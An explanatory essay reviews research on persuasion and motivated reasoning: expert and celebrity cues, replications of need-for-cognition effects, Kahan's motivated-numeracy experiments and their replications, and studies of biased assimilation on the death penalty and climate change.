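An endorser's fame works in much the same way as expertise. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann showed undergraduates a magazine advertisement that featured either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. The endorser had more effect on students with little involvement in the product, while the arguments had more effect on those with a lot. Athletic ability is usually weaker evidence about a product than professional expertise, so this is a clearer case of people relying on a poor cue. A confident manner can also make a speaker more persuasive. In *Falling vocal intonation signals speaker confidence and conditionally boosts persuasion*, Vaughan-Johnston et al. (2024) found that a falling pitch makes speakers sound confident but makes them more persuasive only under some conditions.

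In a 1976 experiment by Petty, Wells and Brock, distraction made weak arguments more persuasive and strong arguments less so. It seems to have suppressed people's own reactions to the message, both approving and critical. The corrective model predicts that distracted people will move towards the shortcut's answer. That didn't happen here, but the experiment varied only the arguments, so there was no expert or celebrity to sway people.

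These experiments can show only that one group responded less to the quality of the arguments than another. They can't show that a particular person made a mistake, because there is no correct opinion about comprehensive exams.

### Matching the expert and the arguments

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, argue that a speaker's expertise is evidence in the same sense that an argument is. Suppose Dr Smith, an environmental scientist, says we should ban freon because it destroys the ozone layer. One listener believes we should ban whatever destroys the ozone layer, and agrees. Another believes experts are right, and also agrees. Each has combined a fact with a general rule, so Kruglanski and Thompson see no reason to say that they reached their opinions by different processes.

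Kruglanski and Thompson attribute the earlier results to how researchers had presented the cue and the arguments. In 1981 the students got a short statement about the source and then eight developed arguments. Kruglanski and Thompson examined 13 prominent studies from the two research programmes and judged the cue easier to process than the arguments in all of them. Nine studies presented the cue first, and none presented it last. A bored listener might rely on the source only because it is brief and comes early.

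To test this, they gave students at the University of Maryland a one-page CV of a Mr Whittaker, who supported compulsory comprehensive exams. The CV showed a career either in university curriculum studies or in physical education for young children. Some students read a two-sentence summary instead. All the students then read the same letter, which gave six arguments for the exams. The table gives their average attitudes on a scale from −4 to 4. The first two rows come from one experiment and the rest from another, in which the exam would affect everyone and some students had to keep a nine-digit number in mind.

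| Information about the source | Situation | Non-expert | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page | Exam would affect them | −0.95 | 0.22 |
| One page | Exam would not affect them | −0.01 | −0.54 |
| One page | Not distracted | −1.05 | 0.81 |
| One page | Distracted | 0.65 | −0.43 |
| Two sentences | Not distracted | −0.52 | 0.57 |
| Two sentences | Distracted | −0.78 | 1.08 |

When the source's CV was long, expertise made the proposal more persuasive only if the students cared about the issue and could concentrate. When it was short, expertise helped even if they were distracted. The result for long CVs reverses the 1981 pattern, while the result for short ones fits the usual pattern. The groups were small, though, and the fourth row is odd, because distracted students liked the proposal better when the non-expert supported it, which neither theory predicts.

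Another experiment left out the source and had 174 students read two one-sentence arguments and then six longer ones, varying the quality of each set separately. For students whom the exam wouldn't affect, better short arguments raised the average attitude from 0.93 to 2.20, while better long ones made almost no difference (1.51 against 1.59). For affected students, better long arguments raised it from 0.33 to 1.94, and better short ones had no reliable effect. The short arguments, like the expert in 1981, mainly influenced the students whom the exam wouldn't affect.

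Defenders of two routes can reply that the CV biased how the involved students read the letter and wasn't itself treated as evidence. The letter mixed four fairly weak arguments with two strong ones, and Chaiken and Maheswaran had found this kind of bias with mixed messages. Kruglanski and Thompson tested the idea by having students list the thoughts they'd had while reading. With the one-page CV, expertise affected opinions through students' thoughts about exams in general and new arguments of their own, not through their thoughts about the letter's arguments. With the two-sentence summary, it did work through thoughts about the letter, which fits the defenders' reply. But the students listed these thoughts after giving their opinions, so some may be rationalisations.

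Petty and Cacioppo can also accept the CV results, because in their model, people who think hard can treat a fact about the source as an argument. The history of persuasion research also supports the idea of several processes. According to *Persuasion*, an overview of the field, early researchers looked for a single process by which each variable worked and got many inconsistent findings.

Kruglanski and Thompson don't deny that motivation and ability affect how much people think. Their experiments count against the narrower idea that inattentive people rely on the source in particular. Inattentive people seem to rely on whatever is short and easy, so a slogan can mislead them as well as an expert's title can.

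### A failed replication and a smaller effect

Some people enjoy hard thinking more than others, and psychologists measure this with a questionnaire on "need for cognition". If the elaboration likelihood model is right, people who enjoy thinking should respond more to the quality of arguments. Cacioppo, Petty and Morris found this in 1983, again with arguments for comprehensive exams. They compared students from the top and bottom thirds of the scale, and the interaction between need for cognition and argument quality accounted for 17% of the variation that the other effects did not explain.

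In *Many Labs 3*, Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) repeated this study and nine others at 20 universities and colleges. The 2,365 students in this replication still found the strong arguments better, but the difference explained about 3% of the variation, compared with 59% in 1983. The interaction was not significant (p = .72).

One possible reason is that the questionnaire had only six items and was less reliable than the full version. Ebersole and colleagues doubt that this could have wiped out the effect in such a large sample. Students also hardly distinguished strong arguments from weak ones, which may have left little difference for a love of thinking to enlarge. But the interaction was not larger at the universities where argument quality mattered more, and if anything it was smaller.

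Petty and Cacioppo responded in 2016 with a list of possible flaws in the replication. Luttrell, Petty and Xu tested some of them in 2017 by comparing the Many Labs procedure with a revised one. Only the revised procedure produced the predicted interaction, which suggested that the replication had failed because of its method.

Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, repeated that comparison in nine places with 1,219 people. The revised procedure again produced the interaction, but it explained only about 2.4% of the variation, roughly a seventh of the 1983 figure. The 1983 study left out people in the middle of the scale, which makes a trait look more important and may explain part of the drop. They also found no reliable evidence that the revised procedure worked better than the Many Labs one (p = .135), though they would still choose it, with large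 samples, for future studies. The effect is probably real but small, and the Many Labs procedure may not explain the earlier failure. There have apparently been few other replications. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only Many Labs 3, with the outcome "mixed".

These projects measured how much people like to think. They did not repeat the 1981 experiment, in which researchers randomly assigned students to have a stake in the exam or not. Kruglanski and Thompson's study of 174 students found a similar effect of having a stake, so a rival laboratory's results support the direction of the 1981 finding. The size of the effect is much less certain, because both experiments were small and the related effect of need for cognition was much smaller in larger samples.

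### Is it a mistake to trust an expert?

Someone who asks "is this an expert?" instead of "is this a good argument?" may have swapped a hard question for an easy one, but often the listener can't answer the hard question, and the easy one is still informative. Suppose a student thinks an exam policy is equally likely to be good or bad. If the Carnegie Commission judges such policies correctly 80% of the time and a high school class 55% of the time, the student should be 80% confident that the policy is good after hearing that the commission supports it, and 55% confident after hearing that the class does.

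Relying on the source also saves effort. Petty and colleagues quote earlier researchers who thought it might be irrational to examine every persuasive message, since nobody has the time. Students who wouldn't have to take the exam had little reason to work through eight arguments. But they heard the arguments anyway, and a commission with good data would surely have used it, so an anecdote about somebody's friend should have made them suspicious. If they made a mistake, it was probably in being almost as favourable after the commission's weak arguments (0.25) as after its strong ones (0.40).

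The affected students may have made the opposite mistake. The strong arguments they read relied on statistics they couldn't check, so it should have mattered whether a national commission or a school class had collected them. But the students were about equally favourable either way (0.64 and 0.61). They may have assumed that a class can copy out figures correctly, or they may have judged the source by its arguments. Across the whole experiment, students rated the author's qualifications at 7.6 out of 11 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones, a bigger gap than between the commission and the class (6.8 and 5.7). Judging a source by its arguments is sensible for people who can tell good evidence from bad, but it could also let a speaker look like an expert by making up statistics.

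Oswald and Hart, in *Trust Based on Bias*, think it is perfectly rational to take an expert's word, but that speakers can exploit this trust. They discuss a 2004 newspaper advertisement in which the Swiss party UDC opposed easier naturalisation for the children and grandchildren of immigrants. It quoted Sami Aldeeb, a specialist in Arabic and Muslim law, as saying that the Muslim share of the population tripled every ten years and that Muslims would be the majority in twenty years. The words came from a tabloid interview that Aldeeb had not approved for publication, and he had actually been arguing for integration. Readers had no way of knowing this, and Oswald and Hart conclude that readers had no reason to ask critical questions.

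Readers deserve more blame than that. They couldn't check the quotation, but they could see that a lawyer was forecasting population, so they could have asked Walton's question about the expert's field. They could also have worked out that the trend had to end, because a group that makes up more than half of a country can't triple its share in the next ten years. The advertisement gave no reason to think the trend would last twenty years.

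## A table of data on skin cream and on gun control

People misinterpret data even when they can see the data themselves and don't have to trust an expert. In one well-known experiment, the people who were best with numbers split along political lines more than everyone else did. That would count against the corrective model, because these are the people most likely to check a first answer.

### Did the cream work?

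Suppose researchers have tested a new cream for skin rashes. Rashes sometimes get better or worse on their own, so the researchers gave the cream to one group of patients and not to another. Two weeks later they counted how many patients in each group had got better and how many had got worse.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

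Were the people who used the cream more likely to get better than those who didn't, or more likely to get worse?

Most people get this wrong, usually by taking one of two shortcuts. Some compare 223 with 75 and see that the cream users mostly got better. But so did the people without the cream. Others compare 223 with 107 and see that more people got better with the cream than without it. But 298 people used the cream and only 128 didn't, so there were more users to get better in the first place. The right comparison is between the shares of each group that got better:

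with the cream: 223 / (223 + 75) = 223 / 298 = 75%
without the cream: 107 / (107 + 21) = 107 / 128 = 84%

The question is only what this table shows, and the one right answer is that the people who used the cream did worse. A doctor might still want another trial before giving up on the cream, because the difference is close to the usual borderline for statistical significance.

### The same numbers about guns

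Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave problems like this to 1,111 American adults. They chose the numbers so that both shortcuts lead to the wrong answer, which makes the table a conflict item like the bat-and-ball problem. Each person saw one of four versions. Two were about the cream and differed only in their column headings, so the cream made rashes worse in one and better in the other.

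In the other two versions, the same numbers stood for cities. Some cities had banned people from carrying concealed handguns in public and others hadn't, and the columns showed how many cities had seen crime go down or up over the next year. In one version, crime went down in 223 of the cities with a ban and up in 75, and it went down in 107 of the cities without a ban and up in 21. Cities with a ban were therefore more likely to see crime rise (25% against 16%). The other version swapped the column headings, so cities with a ban were more likely to see crime fall. The arithmetic was the same in all four versions, but the right answer could suit conservatives, liberals or neither.

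The researchers combined party and ideology into one political scale. They also used nine word problems, including the Cognitive Reflection Test, to measure numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and the habit of using it. The average score was 3.7.

Overall, 59% of people gave the wrong answer. On the skin cream problem, only 48% of the more numerate half answered correctly, but 75% of the most numerate tenth did, and politics made no real difference. On the gun problem, only 57% of the most numerate tenth answered correctly. Kahan and colleagues then used a statistical model to compare someone who had solved seven of the nine word problems with someone who had solved three. The table shows how many percentage points more likely the more numerate person was to read the gun data correctly, with margins of error.

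| | Data show that the ban raised crime | Data show that the ban cut crime |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 11 (±20) | 32 (±20) |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |

Numeracy helped people a lot when the right answer suited their side, but not reliably when it didn't, so it widened the political gap in accuracy. Less numerate people were 25 percentage points more likely to be right when the data favoured their side than when the data contradicted it. Among numerate people, the gap was 45 points.

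Numerate people didn't read the data worse than others, since all four figures in the table are positive. The numerate were further apart only because they found the right answer more often when they liked it.

The evidence for this widening is also weaker than the finding's fame suggests. The difference between the two gaps is 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so it could be as small as 4. About 110 people were in the top tenth on numeracy, and roughly half of them were given a gun-control problem, which leaves perhaps a dozen for each combination of party and result. The model also uses the rest of the sample, but its estimates are least reliable at the top of the scale, where the effect is supposed to be largest.

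The researchers also found, unexpectedly, that a person of average politics and numeracy was 26 points more likely to be right when the data showed that the ban had raised crime than when they showed that it had cut crime. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people of all political views expected the ban not to work. If so, people's prior beliefs about the ban affected their answers separately from their party.

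### Why better reasoners might be more partisan

Kahan explains the result with the thesis of motivated System 2 reasoning. It has six premises.

1. A few factual questions have become badges of group membership. In the United States, whether gun control cuts crime is one of them, but whether antibiotics cure infections is not.
2. On these questions, people gain almost nothing personally by being right. One person's opinion about global warming affects neither the climate nor the law.
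3. The same people have a lot to lose by disagreeing with their group. They may lose the trust of their friends, their standing in the community or even work.
4. So people feel pressure, mostly without noticing it, to read the evidence in their group's favour.
5. Deliberation can serve this purpose as well as it serves accuracy. Someone who thinks hard can find support for the group's view that others would miss.
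6. People who are better at deliberating, or more inclined to do it, are more successful at this.

It follows that good reasoners should disagree with each other more than poor ones do on questions where people's answers have come to signal which group they belong to, and should be right more often on all other questions.

Kahan's argument that the bias serves the individual rests mainly on premises 2 and 3. On this view, misreading a table about handguns does a conservative no harm, while a change of mind could do a lot, so the misreading isn't stupid. Kahan and colleagues call this "expressive rationality", because the belief expresses loyalty to a group. They think the result is terrible for society, which needs people to agree on the facts before it can choose good policies. It works like overfishing, where each boat gains by catching more and all of them lose when the fish run out. They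 conclude that better science teaching won't end disputes of this kind, and that the remedy is to keep factual questions from becoming signs of group loyalty.

The result on the gun problem contradicts the corrective model's fourth prediction, that deliberation reduces motivated reasoning. If it did, the political gap should have been smallest among the most numerate people, but it was largest among them.

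The argument from self-interest has weak points. False beliefs can harm the people who hold them. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, note that scepticism about COVID-19 vaccines became a sign of belonging in some conservative groups, although refusing the vaccine could be fatal. People can also keep their friends by saying the right things without believing them, so the argument explains what people say better than what they believe. And the participants answered an online survey that their friends would never see, so the bias must have been a habit they brought from situations where it benefits them.

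### When to stop thinking

Kahan and colleagues also propose a mechanism. Everyone quickly gets an answer from one of the shortcuts. Numerate people who like this answer stop there and get the problem wrong, as most other people do. Numerate people who dislike it keep going, work out the percentages and get it right. Less numerate people may dislike the answer just as much, but they can't find the right one. The less numerate did worse than the numerate even when the right answer suited their party, so people weren't simply ticking whichever answer suited it.

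Glüer-Pagin and Spectre argue that this mechanism motivates people to reason but is not motivated reasoning. Kahan defines politically motivated reasoning as changing the weight given to evidence depending on whether it suits one's group. Numerate people who keep going give the numbers the weight they deserve, and those who stop early make a mistake that people also make about skin cream. The wish affects whether they do the calculation, not how they do it. If this is right, the experiment gives much less support to the idea that people protect their identity by distorting evidence.

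This dispute is partly about words, since someone who checks only the answers they dislike is biased in an ordinary sense and will end up with more false beliefs that suit them than false beliefs that don't. But the distinction matters for the corrective model, in which motivation is one of the things that prompt people to check an intuitive answer. A partisan who checks only unwelcome answers fits that model quite well, and making such people check every answer should shrink the political gap. If they instead use deliberation to explain away unwelcome data, more thinking should widen the gap. The gun experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it compared people with different skills and didn't vary how much they thought.

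### Judging a test of open-mindedness

Kahan had reported a similar pattern earlier. In *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (2013), he had 1,750 American adults take the Cognitive Reflection Test and then rate, on a six-point scale, how far they agreed that it was good evidence of how reflective and open-minded someone is. A control group heard only that psychologists believe this. A second group also heard that people who accept climate change score higher than people who reject it, and a third group heard the reverse.

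In the control group, left-wing and right-wing participants both rated the test 3.0 on average. When climate sceptics supposedly did worse, the left rated it 3.5 and the right 2.4. When sceptics supposedly did better, the left rated it 2.6 and the right 3.1. The two sides were about equally biased, and conservatives scored no lower on the test itself than liberals.

The more reflective people showed more bias in one group only. When participants heard that sceptics scored higher, the two sides differed in their chance of agreeing that the test was good, and this gap was 28 points (±19) larger among people who had solved two of the three puzzles than among people who had solved none. When they heard that sceptics scored lower, the gap was only 8 points (±11) larger.

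Kahan suggests that, because climate sceptics are often accused of being closed-minded, the less reflective participants may have misread a dense text that implied the opposite. That is plausible, but it weakens the evidence for partisan deliberation. Reflective people would then be more divided because they had understood the text, not because they were better at defending their side.

The result also doesn't require a wish. Suppose that Anna is 80% sure that people who accept climate change are more open-minded than sceptics. She thinks it equally likely that the test measures open-mindedness perfectly and that it measures nothing. Then she learns that sceptics score higher. A perfect test would give this result only if she is wrong about sceptics, which she thinks has a 20% chance, while a worthless test would give it half the time. By Bayes' theorem,

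probability that the test is good = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 29%

Ben is 80% sure that sceptics are the more open-minded group. The same calculation with 0.8 in place of 0.2 gives him 62%. Anna and Ben disagree about the test by 33 points, although both have reasoned correctly and neither cares how it turns out. In the same way, most people would throw away a thermometer that showed ice as hotter than steam.

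People who score higher on reasoning tasks may rely more on what they already believe about a topic, rather than more on their political identity. Because party and prior belief are correlated, this would look like partisanship that increases with reasoning ability. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand raised this problem in 2021 for research on reasoning ability and partisan bias, and Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand explain it in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023).

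The objection is weaker for the gun table, because people had to say what the data showed, and someone can read a study correctly even if they are sure it is wrong. But some people may have instead answered with what they thought was true after seeing the data.

### Repeating the experiment

Several teams have repeated the gun experiment or adapted it to other topics. They have mostly found that people read a table more accurately when the result suits their politics, but have mostly not found that this bias is stronger in numerate people. Because "motivated numeracy" can mean either finding, reviewers differ on how many of these replications succeeded.

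Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, list four earlier successful replications. Kahan and Peters ran one, with 1,596 people. The others are an American study of several issues, including same-sex marriage and nuclear power; a set of three studies on firearms; and an Australian study of climate change. Stagnaro and colleagues, who look for a stronger bias among numerate people, count one independent success (the Australian study), six failures and three mixed results.

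Connor and colleagues recruited British and Dutch people online and replaced gun control with immigration. Their table showed whether a stricter entry policy made recent immigrants more or less likely to become radicalised. Participants read the table correctly only 43% of the time, about as often as the Americans. The researchers found the bias, since participants' political outlook affected their answers about immigration but not about the cream. They found no sign that it was stronger among more numerate people (p = .72 on one political scale and .87 on the other).

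This study could have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for 1,600 people but could afford only 746. All participants had to spend ten minutes researching their topic online before they saw the table, which may have changed how they read it. The numeracy questions were also easy, and participants averaged 5.4 right out of 7, so the researchers couldn't separate the very numerate from the fairly numerate.

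Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, ran a much larger study. They preregistered it, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they couldn't adjust them to fit the data. According to Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, the replication had about 3,000 participants and found no general tendency for numeracy to strengthen the effect of ideology.

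In 2017, Kahan and Peters replied to reports of failed replications. They argued that detecting the effect requires a large, representative sample of Americans, and that other researchers had used small samples of whoever was easy to recruit. Their point about sample size has some merit, because the effect concerns the most numerate members of each party, and a small sample contains few of them. Kahan had also complained that Mechanical Turk, a website where many researchers recruit people to do small tasks for pay, has too many liberals and too many people who have already seen the Cognitive Reflection Test.

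Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to address this reply. They used a panel recruited at random from the American population, and one of the original authors agreed beforehand that it was representative enough. The study had 2,355 participants, about twice as many as the original. Each person saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes, with the numbers from the original study.

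People were 9.3 points more likely to be right when the result suited their politics, but numeracy helped about equally with congenial and uncongenial results (estimated benefits of 0.111 and 0.110). On gun control, the pattern leaned the opposite way from Kahan's. Less numerate people were 19 points more accurate with congenial results, while for more numerate people the difference was 2 points and could easily have been chance. Only the table about taxes produced something like Kahan's pattern, and it wasn't statistically reliable (p = .069).

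This is the strongest evidence against the claim that numerate people are more partisan, because Kahan's objections to earlier samples don't apply to it. The six failures that Stagnaro and colleagues count also include two 2022 studies on COVID-19. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (2025), Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues gave people in Britain a table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism. Numerate people did much worse on it than on the cream problem (68% against 89%), so politics did reduce their advantage. But their errors did not follow their ideology more closely than other people's did.

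People rarely meet political claims in tables of data, so studies that use news are a helpful addition. In *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected 4,963 ratings of political and non-political news messages from 504 people in the United Kingdom. People favoured messages that suited their views. On political topics, being more reflective was more likely to go with less of this bias than with more, although the link was probably small either way. Similarly, reflective people were no more partisan than others about the political syllogisms.

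### Party or prior belief

Even if numerate people aren't more partisan, partisan bias remains, and it may come from loyalty or from prior belief. Stagnaro and colleagues asked participants for their position on the topic before showing them the table. Participants were 6 points more likely to be right when the result matched what they already believed. Controlling for this reduced the effect of party only slightly, from 9.3 points to 8.1.

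That suggests that prior belief isn't the whole explanation, and Stagnaro and colleagues take it as support for some kind of motivated processing. But a short question about gun control can't capture everything a person believes about it, and party may reflect those other beliefs rather than a motive. For example, a conservative who says that gun control doesn't work may also have read about a city where it failed.

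Yu and Opfer found nearly the reverse in 1,000 American adults. Numeracy didn't increase the influence of party, but it did increase the influence of prior attitude. More numerate people were better at reading data that agreed with their existing views, but not data that disagreed. The same happened with the skin cream. It isn't a partisan issue, but many participants had views on it, and 57% expected a new cream to make rashes worse. Party was also only weakly related to views on guns. The correlation between being conservative and thinking that gun control increases crime was only 0.24.

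These results fit Tappin, Pennycook and Rand's objection, but they are shaky. Yu and Opfer recruited people through Mechanical Turk and hadn't planned the analysis of prior attitudes. Also, among people of average numeracy who saw the gun table, about 62% were right when the ban had cut crime and only 26% when it had raised crime, so most of them answered "decrease" whatever the table showed. Some may have clicked on it simply because it was the first option in the list.

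### Making the table easier to read

Two of these teams also tried to help people read the data. Yu and Opfer showed half of their participants two lines of equal length, one for cities with a ban and one for cities without. On each line, a green part stood for cities where crime had fallen and a red part for cities where it had risen, so people could compare the shares by eye, without dividing. With the lines, 56% were right, against 43% with the table. Yu and Opfer describe this as 75% greater accuracy, but that figure refers to the odds of being right. The share of right answers was about 30% higher.

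The lines improved accuracy as much for skin cream as for gun control, so they did not specifically reduce partisan bias. This is what one would expect if the lines only help people with the arithmetic.

Gustafsson and colleagues went further by doing the arithmetic for people. In their table about prayer rooms, the right comparison was again between 75% and 84%. In their first experiment, 974 people in Britain answered once without help and once with a text that explained the calculation and gave the percentages. The researchers compared people with strongly authoritarian attitudes, who tend to distrust Muslims, with people who had few such attitudes. Before the explanation, 54% of the authoritarian group were right when the table linked more generous rules for prayer rooms to more extremism, but only 31% were right when it linked them to less. In the other group, 52% were right in the first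 case and 71% in the second.

The explanation raised overall accuracy only from 53% to 63%, and it barely reduced the bias. More than a third of the answers were still wrong after people had seen the correct percentages. Gustafsson and colleagues think people skipped the text because mistakes had no consequences for them.

In the second experiment, 1,004 new participants saw the percentages in the table itself, next to the raw numbers. This reduced the bias substantially. People seem to have relied on their beliefs mainly when the data were hard to read, which fits the corrective model better than the idea that they make an effort to defend their side. People who want to explain away a result can still do so when it is easy to read. But the participants only had to say what the table showed, and they could do that correctly without changing their minds about prayer rooms.

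## Arguments about the death penalty and climate change

Anyone who can work out percentages can find the right answer in a table of data. It's harder to judge an argument about whether the death penalty prevents murder or whether people are warming the climate, because readers have to decide how far to trust the evidence and how to weigh it against what else they know. Readers who disagree may be biased, or they may know different things.

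### The same evidence for both sides

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence. They surveyed 151 Stanford University students and chose 48 with strong views, 24 on each side. Each student read about two made-up studies, one that found the death penalty deters murder and one that found it doesn't.

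The students first read a card that gave only a study's result, and rated how far it had changed their views on a scale from −8 to 8. Then they read a description of the study's method, critics' objections and the researchers' replies. They rated how well the study was done and how convincing it was, wrote down their reasons, and rated the change in their views again. They then repeated these steps with the other study.

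Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment with lightly updated materials. One of the invented studies compared ten pairs of neighbouring states. In each pair, only one state had the death penalty, and in eight pairs that state had the higher murder rate. The materials added that critics had said other pairs might give a different result, so the researchers had tried ten more, and seven came out the same way. A supporter of the death penalty could still make the good objection that states with many murders may be more likely to keep it, but an opponent has no reason to look for that objection.

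The table gives the average self-reported change in support for the death penalty among the 1979 students and among 118 people whom Guess and Coppock recruited online in 2014. Positive numbers mean more support.

| What people had just read | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result: it deters murder | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 | −0.4 |
| Result: it doesn't | −0.7 | −0.9 | 0.2 | −2.7 |
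| Details of the study that says it does | 0.8 | −0.9 | 2.2 | −1.1 |
| Details of the study that says it doesn't | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.3 | −1.9 |

In a 1979 experiment, supporters of the death penalty found a study in favour of deterrence 3.2 points more convincing than one against it, while opponents found it 2.2 points less convincing. By the end, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. Lord and colleagues called the lopsided ratings biased assimilation and the widening gap between the two sides attitude polarisation.

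The 1979 students on both sides at first moved a little towards each result. Supporters reported that evidence against the death penalty had made them more in favour of it, and opponents reported that evidence for it had made them more opposed, but only after they had read the details. The 1979 results suggest that the students' quick reaction was fairly reasonable and that further thought made it worse. The 2014 figures don't support this, because neither side moved towards the unwelcome result even before reading the details.

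### Arguing back

Lord and colleagues thought that people accept welcome evidence at face value and examine unwelcome evidence critically. Edwards and Smith (1996) tested this in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* by timing people as they read. They gave 54 students at the University of Michigan 14 short arguments on seven issues, such as abortion, hitting children and the death penalty. One argument was that we should abolish the death penalty because courts might sentence innocent people to death. The opposing argument was that we should keep it because it stops criminals from ever committing another crime. They asked the students to rate how well each conclusion followed from its reason, not whether they agreed with it.

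On five of the seven issues, students took longer to read arguments against their own view and rated them about half as strong as arguments for it. On the other two issues (executing people who committed murder as minors, and checks on drivers' blood alcohol), neither difference was reliable. The students then had three minutes per issue to write down their thoughts about one of the conclusions. They tended to write more when they disagreed with the conclusion, and most of those thoughts were objections.

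Edwards and Smith explain this with a two-step model. An argument automatically brings some relevant beliefs to mind. If it fits those beliefs, the person judges it on that basis. If it doesn't, the person deliberately searches memory for ways to undermine it. Edwards and Smith compared this with the simpler idea that people on each side have stored different facts, so whatever they think of favours their side. That would explain the ratings, but people should then have had as many thoughts about welcome conclusions as about unwelcome ones, and they had fewer.

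The students listed their thoughts after rating the arguments, so the lists show what they could think of then, not necessarily what they thought while reading. People may also read a claim more slowly because it surprises them, whether or not they want to refute it. Edwards and Smith's model allows for this because it doesn't include a motive.

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, thought that such arguments were too tame to provoke anyone. They ran two experiments on gun control and affirmative action with 262 students at Stony Brook University, using material from campaign groups such as the National Rifle Association. They told the students to be objective and to expect to explain the controversy to others. The students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. They argued against opposing arguments, accepted supporting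 ones uncritically, and, when they could choose what to read, mostly picked their own side's arguments. The bias in ratings was clearest among students who felt strongly about the issue and those who knew most about politics.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that bias comes from too little thought. Edwards and Smith's students spent longest on the arguments they underrated, and in Taber and Lodge's experiments the better-informed people were more biased. Edwards and Smith point out that most theories of syllogisms attribute belief bias to a shortcut people take when the logic is too hard for them. That can't be the reason here, because the arguments weren't especially hard.

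As with the gun-control table, the corrective model can explain why people accept welcome arguments without checking them. It has trouble explaining how they respond to unwelcome ones. Someone who checks a table can stop once they have the right percentages, but a search for objections has no such end point, because nearly every real argument has some weakness and people who look for one will usually find it.

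Suppose there are ten studies on each side of a question, and five on each side have a serious flaw that a careful reader would spot. Someone who thinks hard about only the unwelcome studies will correctly reject five of them, keep all ten of the welcome ones, and conclude that the evidence favours their side by two to one.

### Whether the two sides moved apart

The biased ratings are easy to reproduce. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation in four studies, and participants in a 2014 replication of the original experiment rated the two studies much as the Stanford students had. The polarisation is more doubtful. Lord and colleagues asked students how much their views had changed, but didn't compare their views before and after. Someone who has just written an essay defending an opinion may think they have become surer of it when they have only been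 reminded why they hold it.

Taber and Lodge call the 1979 evidence "unconvincing" for this reason. According to Guess and Coppock, none of the replications that measured opinions before and after found that the two sides had moved apart on average. Some individuals do become more extreme, though. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao distinguished between people who moved from a moderate view to an extreme one and people who started out neutral and then formed a view. They found that the first kind of change happens after people read mixed evidence, but not often.

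Taber and Lodge did report polarisation, using six questions that they asked students before and after showing them arguments. They think earlier researchers missed it partly because people who already hold extreme views have no room to move on a single question. But all the students read or chose among arguments from both sides, and there was no comparison group that read none, so it's hard to say whether the arguments pushed the students further apart or whether thinking about the subject for a while would have done the same.

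Guess and Coppock randomly assigned nearly 700 people to read two reports on the death penalty, each of which supported deterrence, contradicted it or was inconclusive. Reading two reports that supported deterrence, rather than two that contradicted it, made people about one point surer on a seven-point scale that the death penalty reduces crime. The effect was the same size for supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Views on the death penalty also moved in the direction of the evidence, but less, by about 0.7 points for supporters and 0.2 for opponents.

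Guess and Coppock also found no backlash in two other experiments, one on the minimum wage and one on gun control, which they ran soon after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Opinions on gun control barely moved. They acknowledge that averages could hide a few people whose opinions moved away from the evidence, but such people must be fairly rare. So most people seem to rate evidence by whether it agrees with their views, yet still move slightly towards it.

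### Climate arguments against the clock

None of these experiments changed how much people could think. Nor did most of the studies offered as evidence that people deliberate to defend their group; they compared better reasoners with worse ones. In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) restricted people's thinking directly and asked them what they already believed.

One study had 1,007 American participants and another had 1,266, with large numbers of Democrats and Republicans in both. Each person read six arguments from a website that collects real arguments on public issues. Three supported the claim that people are causing dangerous warming and three opposed it, and none mentioned parties or politicians. One argument for human-caused warming cited research that temperatures were rising faster than at any time in the past 11,300 years. The opposing version cited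 research that summers in Roman times had been warmer than those of the twentieth century. People rated how far they agreed with each argument from 0 to 100.

Some people could take as long as they liked. The others had to answer within 28 seconds while remembering a pattern of five dots in a 4 × 4 grid. Bago and colleagues chose 28 seconds because an earlier group had needed about that long, on average, just to read an argument.

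The researchers measured party on a six-point scale from strongly Democratic to strongly Republican. To measure prior belief, they asked participants whether human activity changes the climate and, in the second study, how great a risk climate change poses. The two measures were only moderately correlated (0.34 and 0.44), and most Republicans accepted that people are changing the climate, so the researchers could test which one's influence grew when people had time to think.

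If people deliberate to defend their party, Republicans with time to think should agree more with arguments against warming and Democrats less, even if they started with the same beliefs. This pattern didn't appear in either study. Deliberation changed the influence of party by an estimated 1.1 points in the first study and −1.3 in the second (p = .77 and .79). The p-values imply margins of error of roughly 7 and 9 points, so a small effect is still possible.

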